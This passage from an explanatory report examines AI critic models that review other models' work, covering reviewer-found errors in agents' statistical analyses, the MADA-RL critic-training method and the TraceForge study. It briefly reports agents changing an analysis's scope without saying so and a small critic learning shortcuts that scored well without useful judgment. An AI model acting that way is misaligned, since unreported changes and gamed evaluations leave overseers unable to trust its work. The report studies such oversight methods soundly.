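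The study also logged errors that agents made in this work. Claude Fable 5 wrote the analysis code and Claude Opus 5 reviewed it. Across the ten papers, the reviewer recorded 5 errors serious enough to block the results and 41 other major findings. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomization test. Another had built a placebo test, which should show no effect, in a way that included the real effect. Some agents had changed the scope of the analysis without saying so, and many of the remaining findings were ordinary programming bugs.

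A critic model can therefore find substantive errors in the work of a model from the same developer, at least when it can inspect the data and recompute results. The log doesn't include the number of errors the critic missed or its false-alarm rate, although the code's author could rebut a finding with evidence.

In one paper, a policy had taken effect on a single date, and the agents tested the result by pretending that it had started on other dates. The Claude code reviewer found that many of these comparisons still included the real date and repaired the test, which lowered the p-value for the typical estimate from 0.09 to 0.035. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which later judged the choice of methods, rejected the whole test because a calendar date isn't randomly assigned. This is only one case, and Gao and Xiao still consider the test defensible.

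### Training critics on generators' failures

Developers can also train a critic on problems that the generators get wrong. This could remove common generator errors that the critic can learn to correct. The training requires an answer key, so it is easier in mathematics than in research on open questions.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained three generators and three critics from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The generators answer a maths problem, and each critic reads their answers and gives its own. During training, each of the critic's answers receives an advantage, a number that determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages that answer:

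advantage = 2 × (critic's correctness − generators' average accuracy) + length term

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one of four generators was right, so their average accuracy is 0.25. Without the length term, the critic gets 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5 if it is right and 2 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.5 if it is wrong. If three of the four had been right, it would get 0.5 for a right answer and −1.5 for a wrong one. The length term adds at most 0.5 for a short right answer and subtracts at most 0.5 for a long answer.

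A right answer earns a critic 2 points more than a wrong one whether or not the generators fail the problem, so the incentive to be right is the same, even though the formula appears to give more weight to problems they fail. In the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the critic's answer doesn't change the average direction of learning, though it can make learning more or less noisy. The method used here is more complicated, and Pulici and colleagues haven't analysed how the subtraction affects it.

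The gains were small. The trained system averaged 41.9% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, compared with 39.9% when untrained copies of the same model filled all six roles. With critics trained in the standard way, without the special advantage, accuracy was 41.1%, a 0.8-point difference from the trained system that could be chance (p = 0.095). Using identical copies of one generator and one critic instead of three separately trained versions of each gave 41.3%, which was also not significantly different. The trained critics corrected the generators slightly more often than untrained ones did (19.6% against 18.5%). Pulici and colleagues don't report how often critics turned a right answer into a wrong one, the equivalent of a false alarm.

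Even untrained copies improved after reading the generators' answers, from an average of 36.1% to 39.9%. This seems to conflict with the finding that debate leaves average accuracy unchanged. The improvement may amount to voting, since a critic that sees three answers can simply adopt the most common one. The study doesn't compare its system with a vote that uses the same amount of computation, so it can't show how much the criticism itself added.

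Training of this kind also has trouble correcting errors that the critic always makes. If every answer the critic tries is wrong, there is no right answer to reinforce. A blind spot that comes from the shared parent model could therefore survive the training.

A critic may also learn shortcuts during training. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a critic to distinguish a model family's real reasoning from imitations written by a generator. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it learned shortcuts within a few hundred training steps. It still scored well on examples it hadn't seen, but its verdicts gave the generator nothing useful to learn from. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator.

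Wang gives no figures for the failure, and the critic was judging whether reasoning looked genuine, not whether it was correct. The case still suggests a risk in testing a trained critic only on examples like those in its training. A critic that learned to spot fabricated mechanisms by their style could score well on such a test and then approve a false explanation written in a different style.
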